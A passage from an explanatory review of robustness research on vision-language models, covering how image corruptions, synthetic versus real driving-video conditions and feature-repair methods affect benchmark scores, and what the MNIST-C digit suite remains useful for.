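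The results differ on which corruptions do the most harm. Saxena and colleagues found that models often tolerated noise and compression but not changes to the position of details. Glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points even at its lowest severity, while strong darkening lowered them by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3 points. The researchers suggest that vision transformers are sensitive to such changes because these models divide an image into patches. Training data could be part of the explanation, since dark and compressed photographs are common on the web and upside-down ones are not, but the study didn't test this.

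Noise still harms some recent systems, however. Kang, Wu and colleagues tested 14 systems in *Modality Fault Lines* (August 2026), using 273 questions that come with images or video and sound. Heavy noise lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84.2% to 73.6%. Defocus blur lowered it by half a point, and it was slightly higher at low resolution than with the originals. With 273 questions, a one-point difference is about three answers, so only the effect of noise is clearly real. In an even smaller test, reported in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) found that blur made two compact models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2-500M, each miss three more images out of 100.

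The gap between synthetic and real conditions hasn't closed either. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on videos with 12 synthetic corruptions, and every model lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points. The researchers also collected 572 driving videos, nearly all filmed at night or in real rain, snow or fog. Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) beat Cosmos-Reason2 (32 billion) by 3.4 to 7.0 points in the synthetic versions of all four conditions but lost to it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the real ones.

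That reversal should worry anyone who chooses a driving model by its synthetic score. But the weather may not explain it, because the real videos also show different scenes and come with different questions. Cosmos-Reason2 might have won on the same roads even in sunshine. GPT-5.6 Sol (87.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (86.4%) scored highest on the real videos, but neither was tested on the synthetic set, so the results don't show how much corruption lowers either model's score.

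He and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on the synthetic videos, which raised its accuracy on the real ones from 76.7% to 81.1%. Some of this gain may come from practice with the style of question. At a high learning rate, increasing training from half a pass through the data to two passes raised accuracy on new synthetic videos from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered it on real ones from 77.8% to 75.0%. A developer who looked only at the synthetic score would have chosen the model that did worse on real videos. Mu and Gilmer warned of a similar problem with training on a benchmark's own corruptions.

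In another November study, *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also examined the difference between features and the readout. They connected a frozen DINOv3 encoder to four multimodal models through trained connecting layers, which act as a readout for the language model. To handle corrupted images, they trained a module to move the features back toward those of the clean image, and separately tried retraining the connecting layers on clean and corrupted images.

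Retraining the connecting layers on the repaired features improved the result in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. But with retrained layers, the repaired features did better than the unrepaired ones in only 10 of the 36. The gains from retraining were often small. For example, retraining LLaVA-1.5 on repaired features raised its score on the GQA question set from 58.82 to 59.67, and extra training on only clean images produced more than half of that gain. In a check on GQA images, the repair module hadn't brought the features closer to those of clean images, so its failure there doesn't show that better features wouldn't help. The study does show that a multimodal model's corruption score can rise while its encoder stays the same, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for ordinary classifiers.

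### What MNIST-C is for now

MNIST-C is no longer a useful measure of how advanced a vision system is. Its advantage is that researchers can know exactly what a network was trained on. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, all clean, so a network trained only on them from random weights has had no exposure to corruptions such as fog or zigzag lines. This guarantee disappears if the network starts from a web-trained encoder, whose training data may have included MNIST and even MNIST-C.

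Small networks for MNIST also take little compute to retrain, so repeating every condition 20 times is easy. That would have been impractical in the 2023 filtering study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, where each CLIP model took several days to train on eight high-end graphics processors. With 20 runs, the 12.5-point standard deviation that Eastwood and colleagues found on foggy digits would give the mean a standard error of about 2.8 points.

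This makes MNIST-C suitable for studying the exposure question on a small scale. A researcher could add 6, 60 or 600 foggy digits to the 60,000 clean ones and measure how quickly accuracy on fog rises, and whether accuracy on the other 14 corruptions rises with it. If it did, exposure to one corruption would have led to more general features; otherwise, the network would have learned only about fog. Nobody can run such a controlled experiment on LAION, because the number of foggy photographs in it is unknown.

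The suite is also useful for early tests of methods that do more than assign a label. Eastwood and colleagues used it to study how a trained network can adapt to altered images without its original training data. Qin and colleagues used some of its corruptions to test their check for suspicious digits. Both kinds of test benefit from knowing that the corruption is new to the network.

However, findings on MNIST-C may not hold for larger models. Thresholding, for example, has no equivalent for colour photographs. Scale can also bring benefits that a small dataset can't show. Nobody could have predicted CLIP's large lead on sketches from experiments with 60,000 digits, and most of that lead remained after the filtering. A method that fails on MNIST-C for a clear reason may be worth dropping or repairing before anyone puts more resources into it, but one that succeeds there still needs testing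 on photographs.
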